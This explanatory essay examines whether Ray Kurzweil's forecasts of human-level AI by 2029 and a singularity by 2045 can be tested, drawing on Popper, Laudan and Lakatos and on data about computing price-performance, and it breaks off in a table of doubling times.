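# Can Kurzweil's singularity timeline be tested?

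## What Kurzweil forecast and how the argument runs

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and writer, forecasts that artificial intelligence will match human intelligence by 2029. By 2045, he expects a "singularity", his word for a profound jump in human capability as people merge with machine intelligence far more powerful than their own brains. He presents both dates as projections from measured trends, so people argue over whether evidence could ever count against them.

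Kurzweil took up forecasting to help him plan his inventions. *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right—Sort Of*, The New Republic's 2024 review of his latest book, says his best-known inventions, the flatbed scanner and the first reading machine for blind people, came out of pattern recognition. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) recalls concluding in the 1970s that most inventions fail because their timing is wrong. He began to model how fast processors, memory and communications were improving, so that he could design each product for the parts that would exist when it was ready.

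### The two dates

Kurzweil's first book, *The Age of Intelligent Machines*, written in the 1980s, predicted that machines would match human intelligence in the first half of the twenty-first century. He first gave the year 2029 in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), where, The New Republic reports, he claimed that an AI would pass a basic version of the Turing test by then. In that test a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person, both out of sight, and tries to tell which is which. The 2005 book repeated the 2029 forecast and introduced the year 2045.

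Kurzweil has kept both dates, 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the singularity. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he again put the singularity at "around 2045". That year he told the American radio programme Science Friday that human-level AI would probably arrive sooner than 2029, but that he was "sticking with" 2045. TeamDay's *Ray Kurzweil 2029 AGI Prediction* quotes him from a podcast interview of January 2026: "I still predict 2029". He added that AI in 2026 would remind people of artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system able to solve problems across many fields as a person can) but would not convince them. In April he told a conference in San Francisco that AGI would come by 2029 at the latest, according to Cha Min-ju's *Kurzweil: Death from Ageing Will Disappear after 2032* (2026), in the Korean daily *Kukmin Ilbo*. His remarks in Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?*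 (2026), published in November, concern the merger and contain no dates. Fortune also lists him as an adviser to Subsense, a company that works on brain-computer interfaces, so he has a professional tie to the technology that his 2045 date requires.

Kurzweil has kept the date 2029 but changed what he predicts for it. In 1999 and 2005 he predicted that AI would pass the Turing test. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a text from the University of Southern California, quotes him making the far larger claim that AI will by then "do everything that any human being can do". In the January 2026 interview, as Lifeboat Foundation's *The Singularity Countdown* summarises it, he set the Turing test aside because passing it only matches an ordinary person. He now took human-level AI to mean expertise in thousands of fields and the ability to combine insights across them. This change makes the forecast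 harder to fulfil, so it does little to help him avoid being proved wrong, but it does mean that a machine could satisfy the 1999 wording and fail the 2026 one.

### Five links

Kurzweil's argument depends on exponential growth, in which a quantity multiplies by the same factor in each equal stretch of time. The time it takes to double is called the doubling time. He illustrates this with a pond that lily pads are slowly covering. When the pads cover 1/128 of the water, less than 1 percent, the owner sees nothing to worry about, yet seven more doublings will cover the whole pond. That takes three weeks if the doubling time is three days, and six weeks if it is six days. A forecaster who extrapolates such a curve will therefore get the date right only if the estimated doubling time is correct and holds until then.

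The route from computing prices to the singularity has five links:

1. **Computing per dollar grows exponentially.** The quantity here is price-performance, the amount of computation that one inflation-adjusted dollar buys. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, added that the growth was itself speeding up, with a doubling time that had shrunk from three years early in the twentieth century to about one.

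2. **Cheap computing passes the capacity of the brain.** The 2001 essay multiplies 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy that much around 2023. An error in the brain estimate matters less than one might think, because under exponential growth it only shifts the date: he reckoned that a factor of 100 was worth about six years.

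3. **Brain scanning and other biological measurement supply the design of intelligence.** Kurzweil called raw capacity "necessary but not sufficient" and proposed to copy the brain's organisation. In 2005 Kurzweil put the resolution and bandwidth of brain scanning on a yearly doubling. Researchers then had working models of a couple of dozen of the brain's several hundred regions, and he expected a detailed understanding of all of them within two decades.

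4. **Software follows, and gives human-level AI by 2029.** He expected effective software models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s. Together with the hardware, they would let a computer pass the Turing test by the end of the decade.

5. **Progress feeds on itself, and nanotechnology joins brains to machines by 2045.** A machine with human abilities would also have a computer's speed, its exact memory and its ease of copying skills from other machines. It could redesign itself, and each round of redesign would make the next one faster. Meanwhile nanobots, robots about the size of blood cells, would enter the capillaries of the brain and connect neurons to outside computers. The trade site NAB Amplify reports that in a 2024 talk he dated that connection to the 2030s. Since biological intelligence stays roughly fixed while the machine part keeps doubling, the machine part ends up as most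 of the mind.

Kurzweil's forecast does not depend entirely on turning brain scans into software. In 2001 he called copying the brain the "most compelling" route, but the same essay described another, in which researchers could train large neural networks (programs loosely modelled on nerve cells) to read and then have them work through the world's books and journals. Human-level AI might therefore still arrive by 2029 even if brain science fell behind schedule, and the date would then be right although part of the reasoning behind it was wrong.

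Kurzweil supports the timing of the software with less arithmetic than any other part of his argument. AI Impacts, a research project on AI forecasting, reconstructs his reasoning in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*. On its account, he argues that tools for observing the brain double in resolution each year, databases of scans double about as fast, and working models follow closely behind the data. AI Impacts points out that he never compares the pace of software with that of hardware or measures it in years. He says the software will develop fast, but doesn't explain why it would arrive by 2029 rather than 2049.

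### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil's argument has five steps, and he holds that they are not independent because one process drives them all. He calls it the law of accelerating returns: any evolutionary process, including technology, speeds up exponentially because each stage supplies better tools for making the next. Engineers, for example, use today's computers to design tomorrow's. The rate of growth also rises, because people spend more on improving a technology as it becomes more cost-effective. If the steps were independent, the whole argument would be weaker than any one of them, and with a four-in-five chance for each step, all five would hold about one time in three.

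The 2001 essay turns this into a small model. Let V be the computing power that a fixed sum buys and W the world's accumulated knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil makes two assumptions:

- Computing power is proportional to knowledge: V = c₁W.
- Knowledge grows in proportion to computing power: dW/dt = c₂V.

Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W, so W grows exponentially with a doubling time of ln 2/(c₁c₂). Kurzweil then lets spending on computing, N, grow exponentially too, so that dW/dt = c₁c₂NW. The growth rate then rises exponentially, which he calls double exponential growth. The general formula he prints for this case has the square of time in its exponent, so it accelerates more slowly than a double exponential, but the curve he fits to the twentieth-century data is a true double exponential. On that fitted curve, the doubling time falls from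 about fourteen months in 2001 to about eight in 2049.

The model shows how the two feedbacks would work, but it isn't evidence that they do. It produces exponential growth because it assumes strict proportionality. If the pace of learning instead grew with the square root of computing power, computers four times as powerful would only double it. Knowledge would then grow roughly with the square of time, and each doubling would take longer than the last. We need data to tell which assumption fits the world.

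Kurzweil anticipated the standard objection that exponential growth in nature eventually stops, as when rabbits in a new habitat multiply until they exhaust the food. He agrees that every particular technology follows an S-shaped curve and levels off, and in 2001 he predicted that transistors on flat chips would stop shrinking steadily by 2019 at the latest. But he argues that when one method nears its limit, engineers move to another, as they moved from electromechanical calculators to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits, so overall growth remains exponential. He expected three-dimensional circuits to come next, and he expected computing not to reach its physical limits until after this century.

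The law is supposed to connect these links by implying that computing will keep getting cheaper after any one kind of chip reaches its limits, that brain scanning will improve on a similar curve, and that self-improving machines will continue an old pattern, when they might otherwise seem to be a new and doubtful assumption. The argument therefore depends heavily on how widely the law applies. In 2001 and 2005, Kurzweil extended it to all of evolution, from the first cells onward. In the introduction to his 2024 book, he makes the more modest claim that information technologies get cheaper "because each advance makes it easier to design the next stage". This version supports the computing link well enough, but it gives much less support to the forecast of nanobots in capillaries.

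### What would have to be true in 2045

In 2005 Kurzweil defined the singularity as a period of technological change so rapid and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. Growth rates stay finite in both books despite the mathematical name, and in 2024 he calls the term a metaphor. Kurzweil expects people to take part in the change themselves, whereas Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist who popularised the word, meant runaway change following the creation of entities more intelligent than people.

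Kurzweil's date for the singularity comes from a calculation, since his verbal definition does not imply a year. AI Impacts reconstructs the calculation from the 2005 book. In the early 2030s, $1,000 would buy 10¹⁷ calculations per second. The world would be spending $10¹² a year on computing, enough for a billion such purchases, so each year's new machines would add at least 10²⁶ calculations per second, which was Kurzweil's estimate for all living human brains together. He placed the singularity in the mid-2040s, when $1,000 would buy 10²⁶ calculations per second and a year's production would equal a billion times all human intelligence at the time he wrote.

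Kurzweil rejected the early 2030s as the date of the singularity because he thought the expansion of intelligence would not yet be profound enough. AI Impacts finds this reasoning unclear, and it is hard to disagree, since a world that builds the equivalent of all human brains every year already sounds disrupted. The billionfold figure might serve as an upper bound, a point by which something drastic should have happened, but the calculation gives no reason to choose that figure in particular.

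The arithmetic also requires rapid hardware improvement. Going from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ in thirteen to fifteen years takes about thirty doublings, or one every five or six months. The reconstruction allows a higher starting point in the 2030s, which would lengthen this to eight or nine months. Either pace is faster than the yearly doubling Kurzweil reported in 2005. The gain he reports for 2005 to 2024, a factor of about 11,200 per dollar, is a doubling roughly every sixteen months. Computing would therefore have to improve considerably faster than its recent exponential pace to meet the 2045 date on its original terms.

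Kurzweil has since described the event in other numbers:

| When | Condition for 2045 | What the number multiplies |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 book, as AI Impacts reconstructs it | A year's new computing capacity is a billion times all human intelligence at the time of writing | World output of hardware |
| 2024 book, Kurzweil | People who have merged with AI have millions of times the computational power of their biology | Computing power joined to human minds |
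| January 2026 interview, as Lifeboat Foundation summarises it | Merging with AI brings a thousandfold increase in intelligence | Intelligence, with no unit given |

An undated press piece, *Ray Kurzweil's predictions*, attributes another version to him, in which humans multiply their "effective intelligence a billion fold" by merging. In the 2024 book, as quoted in The New Republic, he also writes that "we will extend our minds many millions-fold by 2045".

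These conditions differ, though the year has remained 2045 throughout. Chip production alone could meet the 2005 condition, while the 2024 condition requires a working link between brains and computers but far less hardware. If one brain performs 10¹⁶ calculations per second, a millionfold extension for ten billion people would require 10³², a thousandth of the yearly output that the 2005 condition requires. The thousandfold version, which comes from a summary rather than Kurzweil's own text, raises a further difficulty because there is no accepted scale on which one mind is a thousand times as intelligent as another.

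The five links are claims of several kinds. Anyone with price records can measure how much computing a dollar buys, and a laboratory can measure a scanner's resolution. A brain's capacity in calculations per second is an estimate that depends on what one chooses to count. The steps from better scans to a design for intelligence, and from past growth to another two decades of it, are inferences. "Human-level" and "a billion times" are definitions, so no observation can show them to be false. How much of each date rests on measurement, how much on inference, and how much on Kurzweil's choice of definitions?

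## What makes a dated forecast a scientific claim

People who argue over whether Kurzweil's dates are science usually take their standard from the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that a theory is scientific only if it is falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would contradict it. Easson (1976), in *An Examination of Sir Karl Popper's Political Philosophy*, traces the idea to 1919 and 1920, when Popper was studying Marxism and the psychology of Freud and Adler and saw that each theory seemed to be confirmed everywhere. His standard doesn't depend on whether a theory is true, since he knew that science often errs and that a pseudo-science can be right by luck. Kurzweil's forecast of human-level AI in 2029 could therefore come true and still have been unscientific by that standard.

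### Popper's case against prophecy

Popper was also hostile to forecasts of history. In *Prediction and Prophecy in the Social Sciences*, a chapter of *Conjectures and Refutations* (Popper, 1962), he attacked what he called historicism, the belief that history has a plot and that whoever works it out can foretell the future. Marxism was his main example.

He began with the conditional predictions that scientists ordinarily make. If you heat a kettle enough, the water boils. If a government controls prices during a shortage and can't punish offenders, a black market develops. Scientists can turn such a statement into an unconditional prediction once they know that its conditions hold. For example, a doctor who has diagnosed scarlet fever can predict a rash. A prophet makes an unconditional prediction without that backing, perhaps on the basis of a dream, though it may still come true.

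Popper thought scientists could derive long-range forecasts in this way only for systems that are "well-isolated, stationary, and recurrent". Astronomers can predict eclipses far ahead because empty space isolates the solar system from outside interference and its motions repeat. He argued that society is not this kind of system.

Karl Popper argued that long-range forecasts can be scientific only for systems that are isolated, stationary and recurrent. Computing doesn't meet these conditions, because chip factories depend on credit, trade and electricity, Kurzweil's thesis is that the pace of improvement changes, and the history of computers has happened only once. But Popper's requirement is too strict if it rules out every long forecast about society. Demographers can estimate how many sixty-year-olds a country will have in 2045 because those people are already past forty. They assume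 that no great war, plague or migration intervenes, and they can state that assumption. Kurzweil should likewise list the conditions his dates depend on and give reasons to expect them to hold. The list for computing prices might include continued investment, peace in the places that make chips and some remaining room for physical improvement, while the list for the singularity would have to include discoveries that nobody has made.

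Popper's next distinction, between laws and trends, is more damaging. Farnam Street's *The Central Mistake of Historicism* reprints passages on it from his book *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). Popper explains a thread's snapping by combining a law, that any thread of this structure breaks under more than one pound, with a condition, that somebody hung two pounds on it. A trend, by contrast, only describes what happened while certain conditions lasted, and Popper thought the historicist's central mistake was to project it forward as though it needed no conditions.

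Popper added that nobody can test a universal law on a single case. The evolution of life and the development of a society are each a unique process. However carefully you watch one caterpillar, you won't learn that it will become a butterfly. In the 1962 chapter he went further, accepting as historical fact that plants and animals have changed but denying that there is any law of evolution.

This is a serious problem for the law of accelerating returns in its broad form, because Kurzweil drew it from a single history running from the first cells to the microchip. The problem is less serious for his narrower 2024 version, which covers more than one information technology. Someone could formulate that version from processors and memory, then test it on a technology not used to formulate it. Such cases aren't fully independent, since most new machines use the same chips, but they still provide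 more than one history for testing the law.

Popper also accused historicists of lacking imagination, because they can't conceive of conditions under which their favourite trend would disappear. This criticism only partly applies to Kurzweil, who accepts that computing has physical limits. But his model lets spending on computing grow exponentially, which can't continue indefinitely. If spending started at 1 percent of the world economy and grew by 20 percent a year while the economy grew by 3 percent, it would equal the whole economy after about thirty years. These rates are only illustrative, but spending that keeps growing faster than the economy will eventually reach that limit, so a forecaster who relies on rising investment should say when it will stop rising.

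The last of Popper's arguments was the one he considered decisive. A blog essay, *Can we predict the future course of history?*, sets it out from the preface that he wrote in 1957:

1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences human history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Nobody can therefore predict the future course of history.

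The argument depends on the second step. Popper's reason for it was that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". According to the essay, if someone in 1957 had had a clear idea of the internet and how it would work, that idea would have been part of what was known in 1957. Mises Wire, an economics institute's online magazine, reads Popper the same way and singles out this step as the philosophically interesting one. Popper admitted that his short argument for the step wasn't a proof. He offered a formal proof elsewhere, published in 1982, that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results.

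But predicting "how knowledge will grow" requires having already made a discovery only if you are predicting the discovery's content. You can forecast that engineers will find some way to double the calculations a dollar buys without knowing how they will do it. An insurer can likewise forecast how many houses will burn next year without knowing which ones, and a price index combines the effects of many inventions without describing any of them. Kurzweil has compared this to predicting the pressure of a gas, which physicists can do even though nobody can follow a single molecule.

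The comparison is loose, because physicists have a theory of why the motions of molecules average out, and no one has an equally good theory of why inventions should. Popper would probably have objected to forecasting computing prices, because he said that his refutation covers historical developments to the extent that new knowledge influences them, and new knowledge influences chips a great deal. But his logic doesn't rule out price forecasts, and we can only judge their accuracy against the data.

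Forecasting human-level AI doesn't require predicting the content of a discovery either, as long as the forecaster specifies only what the machine will do, not how. It is difficult because there is nothing to count. Researchers who don't know which ideas are missing can't say how many are, and there are no earlier human-level AIs to extrapolate from. Popper's argument is strongest against Kurzweil's original proposal to copy the brain's organisation into software, because that depends on a theory of the brain that neuroscientists don't yet have.

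### Four questions about five claims

Larry Laudan, an American philosopher of science, argued in 1983 that philosophers should stop looking for a single test that separates science from everything else. He complained that Popper's criterion counts even a crank's false claims as scientific, because a claim that has been shown to be false is falsifiable. He thought it more useful to ask how well a claim has been tested and how strong the evidence for it is.

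His advice helps here, because the argument over whether Kurzweil's timeline is "scientific" mixes up four questions:

- Could any observation contradict the claim?
- Can anyone test it before its date arrives?
- Does present evidence support it?
- Does a mechanism explain why it should be true?

The answers can easily differ. "The Moon will fall into the sea next Tuesday" is an admirably falsifiable statement with nothing in its favour, and doctors had good evidence that aspirin relieved pain long before anyone could explain how. Kurzweil and his followers make claims of at least five sorts, which do very differently:

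| Claim | Could an observation contradict it? | Can anyone test it early? | Does evidence support it? | Does a mechanism explain it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 will buy a stated amount of computing by a stated year | Yes, the prices of that year | Partly: earlier prices show whether the trend is holding | Yes, decades of price records | Partly: better tools and more investment |
| A machine will pass a written Turing test by 2029 | Yes, once someone fixes the rules | Yes, by holding the test early, though only a pass would settle it | Yes, the progress of conversational AI | Partly: programs trained on human writing learn to imitate it |
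| The singularity will come by 2045 | Only once someone fixes the definition | Only its supposed preconditions | Indirectly, through other trends | Kurzweil proposes one, but nobody has seen it work on that scale |
| The singularity will come some day | No | It has no date | The same indirect evidence | The same proposal |
| Technology tends to accelerate | Not until someone chooses a measure and a period | It has no date, but past data can test a precise version | It depends on the measure | Partly: tools help people make better tools |

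Events can prove or refute the claim that a singularity will come "by 2045", provided that people agree on what to look for. If the claim is only that one will come "some day", a single clear case would prove it, but no observation could refute it, because more years always remain. The reverse is true of a universal law, which one counterexample refutes and no number of favourable cases proves.

Kurzweil's published conditions for 2045 currently disagree, since only some of them require a link between brains and machines. If chip factories reached the billionfold figure in his 2005 book but no one's brain was connected to a machine, his supporters and critics could each quote a text that supported their view. The Turing test raises the same problem on a smaller scale, because deceiving a stranger for five minutes is far easier than surviving hours of expert questioning. That problem is easier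 to fix, because Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor wrote detailed rules for the test when they bet on the 2029 date.

A forecaster can also retreat from a dated claim to an undated one. If 2045 passed without a singularity, that would refute Kurzweil's forecast but not the claim that one will happen some day. Anyone who still expected a singularity would be consistent, but would no longer be defending Kurzweil's forecast.

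Waiting for 2045 is a poor way to test a forecast that people want to use now. Researchers could instead check each step in the argument as its own dates arrive, or try the method on the past. *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes a passage in which Peter Turchin, who builds mathematical models of historical change, explains that he tests his models' predictions against historical data to find out which theories are correct. He reserves the word "prophecy" for unconditional statements about the future. A forecaster could likewise test Kurzweil's method with a hindcast, which would mean giving it only the data up to 1990 and comparing its output with what followed.

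Neither test checks the date itself, which could turn out right even if one of the links failed. If 2029 passed without human-level AI, something in the argument must have been wrong, but we wouldn't know which part from the missed date alone. The French physicist Pierre Duhem noticed that experimenters face this problem too, since they always test a hypothesis together with assumptions about their instruments. Measuring each link separately makes it easier to find the faulty one.

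The claim that technology tends to accelerate is the hardest of the five to test, because "tends" allows for any exception and "technology" has no unit of measurement. The choice of measure can even reverse the answer. Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick*, a hostile blog article, mentions the physicist Jonathan Huebner, who holds that the rate of innovation peaked in 1873 or 1916, depending on the measure.

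### When a new technology takes over

When a critic points to a technology that has stalled, Kurzweil answers that another will take over. His answer might be a real discovery about technology or an excuse that works for every failure.

Imre Lakatos, a Hungarian-born philosopher at the London School of Economics, offered a way to tell the difference. He thought Popper had misdescribed how scientists behave. In *The methodology of scientific research programmes*, Lakatos (1978) wrote that they don't drop a good theory when an observation contradicts it, but look for something else to blame. If a planet strays from the path Newton's laws predict, an astronomer checks for atmospheric distortion, or calculates where an undiscovered planet would have to be to cause the deviation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) explains that he thought a crude version of Popper's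 rule would make too much of the history of science look irrational, because so many scientists kept hypotheses they should have given up under the rule.

Lakatos therefore judged whole research programmes. A programme has a "hard core" of central claims, such as Newton's laws, and a "protective belt" of further assumptions that its supporters adjust when something goes wrong. Every programme has such a belt, so having one is not a fault. In a progressive programme, the theory leads people to facts nobody expected, as when Edmond Halley used Newton's theory to work out the return of a comet, which came back after both men had died. In a degenerating programme, people only adjust the theory to fit facts they already know. Lakatos classed Marxism as degenerating. Marxists had predicted that the first socialist revolution would break out in the most industrially developed society, and when it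 broke out in Russia, they explained this "after the event".

The law of accelerating returns is the hard core of Kurzweil's programme, and the takeover of one technology by another belongs to the protective belt. The past takeovers in his history of computing earn him little credit on Lakatos's terms, because he knew about all of them when he drew the curve. His 2001 forecast about flat chips is worth more, because he named the technology that would stall, the latest date by which it would stall, and its successor, and he could have been wrong about each.

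Kurzweil didn't limit how long the handover from one computing method to the next might take, so he could describe any slowdown as the gap between two methods. A critic and a supporter could agree on a limit in advance, for example by counting the law as broken if computing per dollar falls tenfold below the projected line. If the projected line doubles every sixteen months, a complete standstill would produce a tenfold shortfall, or about 3.3 doublings, in about four and a half years. If growth merely dropped to half that pace, it would take nearly nine. The rule would therefore detect a slowdown late, but it would specify a result that would refute the takeover claim.

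The defence becomes empty if its proponents change the quantity being measured after disappointing results. Suppose computing per dollar stalled and they switched to total computing worldwide, which can keep rising because people spend more. They could still call the growth exponential, but they would have abandoned their claim about prices. The defence is also empty if it relies on a promise that some unnamed technology will arrive eventually.

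Lakatos wouldn't have let a critic win quickly either. He thought that young programmes might need decades to produce results, that scientists abandon a theory only when they have a better one, and that a person may honestly stay with a failing programme as long as the record of its failures remains public. By his standard, Kurzweil's opponents need a rival account of computing that forecasts prices better than his does, not just a list of his mistakes. Lakatos wasn't neutral, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he wanted a criterion that would classify Soviet Marxism as unscientific, which gives some support to Laudan's suspicion of such criteria.

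### What one miss would prove

A failed forecast may not refute the forecaster's claim, even with a clear definition and a fixed date. If the forecaster says that an event is certain, one miss refutes the claim. If the forecaster gives it an 80 percent chance, one miss doesn't, because such forecasts should miss one time in five. *Induction and Falsifiability in Statistics* states more generally that no probability model can be falsified. A model that gives every outcome some chance doesn't rule any of them out.

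A miss can still count as evidence against a forecaster, and it counts for more when the stated probability was higher. Suppose a forecaster claims to be right 80 percent of the time, and you think it equally likely that he is an expert who meets that claim or a guesser who is right 40 percent of the time. An expert misses with probability 0.2 and a guesser with probability 0.6, so one miss lowers the chance that he is an expert from a half to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.6), or a quarter. If he had claimed to be right 95 percent of the time, the same miss would lower it to about 8 percent.

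Kurzweil generally attaches no probability to his dates, so nobody can do this calculation for his forecasts. His claim in April 2026 that AGI would come by 2029 "at the latest" sounds close to certain. "Around 2045" is much looser, and a singularity in 2050 might or might not satisfy it. If either forecast fails, he can say he only meant "probably", and the science journalist John Rennie has complained about loopholes of this kind in his forecasts. Publishing a percentage and a range of years beforehand would close this loophole. Forecasters can then use scoring rules to judge probabilities over many predictions, but this works poorly for someone with only two main claims.

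### Prophecy, faith or conjecture

The best-known dismissals of the singularity address only one or two of the four questions above, or different questions altogether. In 2008 the psychologist Steven Pinker said that there was "not the slightest reason to believe in a coming singularity". He argued that being able to imagine a future isn't evidence for it, and listed the domed cities, jet-packs and nuclear-powered cars of his childhood that never arrived. He also denied that raw processing power magically solves problems. He was disputing the evidence and the mechanism, not whether the forecast can be tested. His examples suggest that it can be, since people could see that the domed cities hadn't come.

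Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick* calls the movement a "cult" and compares belief in the singularity with belief in resurrection, but its main argument is factual. Kurzweil had reasoned that the brain must be simpler than it looks because its design fits into the genome, which compresses to about 50 million bytes. The article replies that neuroscientists and geneticists keep finding more complexity. It therefore treats Kurzweil's claim as one that evidence can count against.

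In *The same old historicism, now on AI* (2017), the software engineer Christian Perone accuses futurists of historicism. He objects to the scientific status they claim for their predictions, not to the predictions themselves, and compares their exponential laws to the laws of history that Popper attacked. He is right about the broad law of accelerating returns, which Kurzweil uses much as Popper's historicists used their laws. But he goes too far in concluding that the predictions aren't scientific "by any means", because a forecast of next decade's computing prices can be refuted in a way that a law of all evolution can't. Popper's label also needs some care. In *Historical Laws*, a 1959 review of Popper's book, the philosopher Herbert Marcuse complained that Popper had built up "historicism" selectively to connect it with totalitarianism. Showing that Kurzweil resembles a historicist doesn't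 settle which of his claims share the historicist's faults.

*Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic*, by Selmer Bringsjord, Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello, likens belief in the singularity to fideism, the religious view that faith needs no support from reason. This criticism concerns people's grounds for believing, so it could be correct even if the singularity came. It applies more to someone who is sure of a singularity "some day" and would accept no evidence against it than to Kurzweil, who offers measurements and names years. Still, his confidence that nanobots will join brains to computers on schedule goes far beyond anything he has measured.

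Their paper appeared in *Singularity Hypotheses* (2012), whose editors, Eden, Moor and colleagues, wanted to answer complaints of this sort. The editors acknowledged that many speculative forecasts had cast doubt on the subject's rigour. They asked contributors to restate the singularity as a "coherent and falsifiable conjecture" and to examine its empirical value.

The editors got part of the way to a common test. The volume's contents list, headed *The Singularity Hypothesis*, has separate parts on a singularity of artificial superintelligence and a singularity of posthuman superintelligence, which is useful because different observations would count against each. The editors also gave the sceptics their own part and printed replies to them. Vernor Vinge and the futurist Michael Anissimov answered the charge of fideism, that is, of relying on faith rather than evidence. *Why the Singularity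 Cannot Happen*, by the physicist Theodore Modis, drew replies from both Vinge and Kurzweil. Another chapter argues that an intelligence explosion, in which machines design ever better machines, is probable. The contributors disagreed about whether the hypothesis is true, which is normal in science, but also about whether belief in the singularity rests on evidence at all, so the editors can't be said to have secured a common test.

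Eden and colleagues also cover more than Kurzweil's timeline, describing their subject as conjectures about the intelligence explosion, transhumanism and whole brain emulation. A testable statement about an intelligence explosion would probably be conditional, such as "if machines become able to improve their own design, their abilities will grow at a specified rate." Popper could have accepted a statement of that form as scientific, but it would give no reason to prefer 2045 to 2145 unless someone also showed when the condition would be met.

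## Measuring the price-performance of computing

The price of computing is the best-documented part of Kurzweil's argument, but published doubling times for price-performance range from under one year to almost five. They differ mostly because analysts built their data series differently or studied different decades.

Comparing two machines gives a rough estimate of how fast the price-performance of computing has improved. MIT FutureTech's *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?* puts the cost of ENIAC, the US Army's electronic computer of 1946, at $7 million in 2024 dollars. ENIAC ran at about 500 floating-point operations (sums on numbers with a decimal point) per second, so one dollar bought about 0.00007 operations per second. In 2023 the chip company AMD sold a graphics card, the RX 7600, for $270. A forum essay from that year, *Super-Exponential versus Exponential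 Growth in Compute Price-Performance*, gives the card's peak speed as 21.4 trillion operations per second, or 79 billion per dollar. Speed per dollar therefore rose by a factor of about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ in 77 years, which is fifty doublings, or one every eighteen and a half months.

The comparison is unfair to ENIAC, which was a complete installation, while a graphics card needs a computer around it. If this and similar choices overstate the modern machine's advantage by a factor of four, correcting for them would remove two of the fifty doublings and lengthen the doubling time by less than a month. In a comparison over six years with four doublings, the same correction would lengthen the doubling time from eighteen months to three years. Measurement choices therefore hardly affect the eighty-year trend, but they can greatly change conclusions about the last few years.

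### Which machines, and how fast they run

Kurzweil plots the leading machines of each period. This saves tracking the thousands of ordinary machines below the line, but a chart of records can never go down. If every new computer in some year were worse value than the last, the chart would show a gap rather than a fall. The investor Steve Jurvetson has extended Kurzweil's chart in the same way to cover 128 years. His latest point, for a 2026 chip, is predicted rather than measured.

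The economist William Nordhaus took a broader sample in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), collecting prices and speeds for 253 devices and comparing the median machines of successive periods. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, weights each chip by how much buyers spent on it in a given quarter. At the end of 2025, the best chip in Epoch's data, Google's TPU v6e, offered about 2.6 times as much computing per dollar as this weighted average, because buyers spent most of their money on Nvidia's chips, which carry high profit margins.

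Analysts must then decide how to measure speed. The easiest figure to find is the theoretical peak, which is the number of processing cores times the operations each can do per clock tick times the ticks per second. Real programs rarely reach it. Nordhaus instead used the time that machines took to complete standard tasks. These were columns of sums for the earliest devices, and included compressing files, playing chess and modelling the weather for recent ones. He considers his figures before 1945 subject to large errors, with estimates for the same machine differing by as much as a factor of three.

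The gap between peak and measured speed has widened since about 2005, when heat stopped engineers from raising clock speeds and they began putting more cores on each chip. *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) extends Nordhaus's work with industry benchmarks that time both a single task and many tasks running at once. Progress on single tasks slowed around 2005, but on many tasks at once it continued at its old pace for another decade. Kurzweil's "calculations per second" doesn't distinguish between single-task and many-task speed.

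Memory causes a similar problem for AI chips. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) examined Nvidia's chips from the mid-2000s to 2025. GPUs, or graphics processing units, were designed for drawing images but also suit the repetitive arithmetic of AI. Their computing speed at 16-bit precision doubled every 1.43 years, while the size of the memory beside the chip and the speed of moving data to and from it each took more than three years to double. A program that spends its time waiting for data will therefore have sped up much less than the chips' peak computing speed.

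### Precision and price

Precision is the number of binary digits, or bits, that a chip uses for each number. Scientists often need 64, and 32 is the usual standard for comparing machines, but many AI programs work well with 16 or fewer. Shorter numbers need less circuitry, so a chip can process more of them at once. Nvidia added hardware for 16-bit arithmetic in 2016, units for multiplying grids of numbers in 2017, and support for 8-bit and 4-bit numbers later. Plotting 16-bit speeds for old chips and 4-bit speeds for new ones therefore makes growth look faster than it would at a single precision. Nvidia's "Huang's law" mixes precisions in this way, and Del Sozzo and colleagues argue that this is partly why its rate of progress is nearly double the rate they found.

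There are two common ways to compare chips that compute at different precisions. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* uses 32-bit peak speeds for every chip, which is consistent but misses most of what AI developers have gained. Epoch AI multiplies the number of operations by the number of bits in each, so two 8-bit operations count the same as one 16-bit operation, and a chip doesn't score higher merely by halving the bits per operation. Epoch's method seems better for AI, but it would be of little use to a researcher simulating the climate at 64 bits.

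The price also needs a definition. Epoch AI's current series uses the price of the card or module alone. For another comparison, Epoch divided the price of a complete eight-chip server by eight, so the figure includes the equipment that connects the chips. If that equipment makes up a growing share of the server's price, the second method will show slower progress. Google and Amazon don't pay market prices for the chips they design themselves. Epoch uses what they pay their manufacturing partners, which makes those chips look cheaper than they would be for an outside customer.

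Comparing old and new prices also requires a correction for inflation, and the result depends on the choice of index. In Nordhaus's data, computing became about 7 trillion times cheaper between 1850 and 2006 relative to prices in general, but 73 trillion times cheaper relative to wages, because wages rose much faster than prices. Both figures are correct, but the first measures how much computing a dollar buys, and the second how much an hour's pay buys. Over three years the correction matters less. Epoch's growth rate is 49 percent a year with the correction and 45 percent without it.

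### Why the doubling times differ

Several of the doubling times below are conversions from annual growth rates, or from the time that a tenfold or larger gain took.

| Series | Machines and dates | What it counts per dollar | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil's 2001 essay | Leading machines of the twentieth century | Calculations per second | 3 years, shrinking to about 1 |
| Kurzweil's recent chart | Leading machines, 1939 to about 2024 | Calculations per second | 1.5 years on average |
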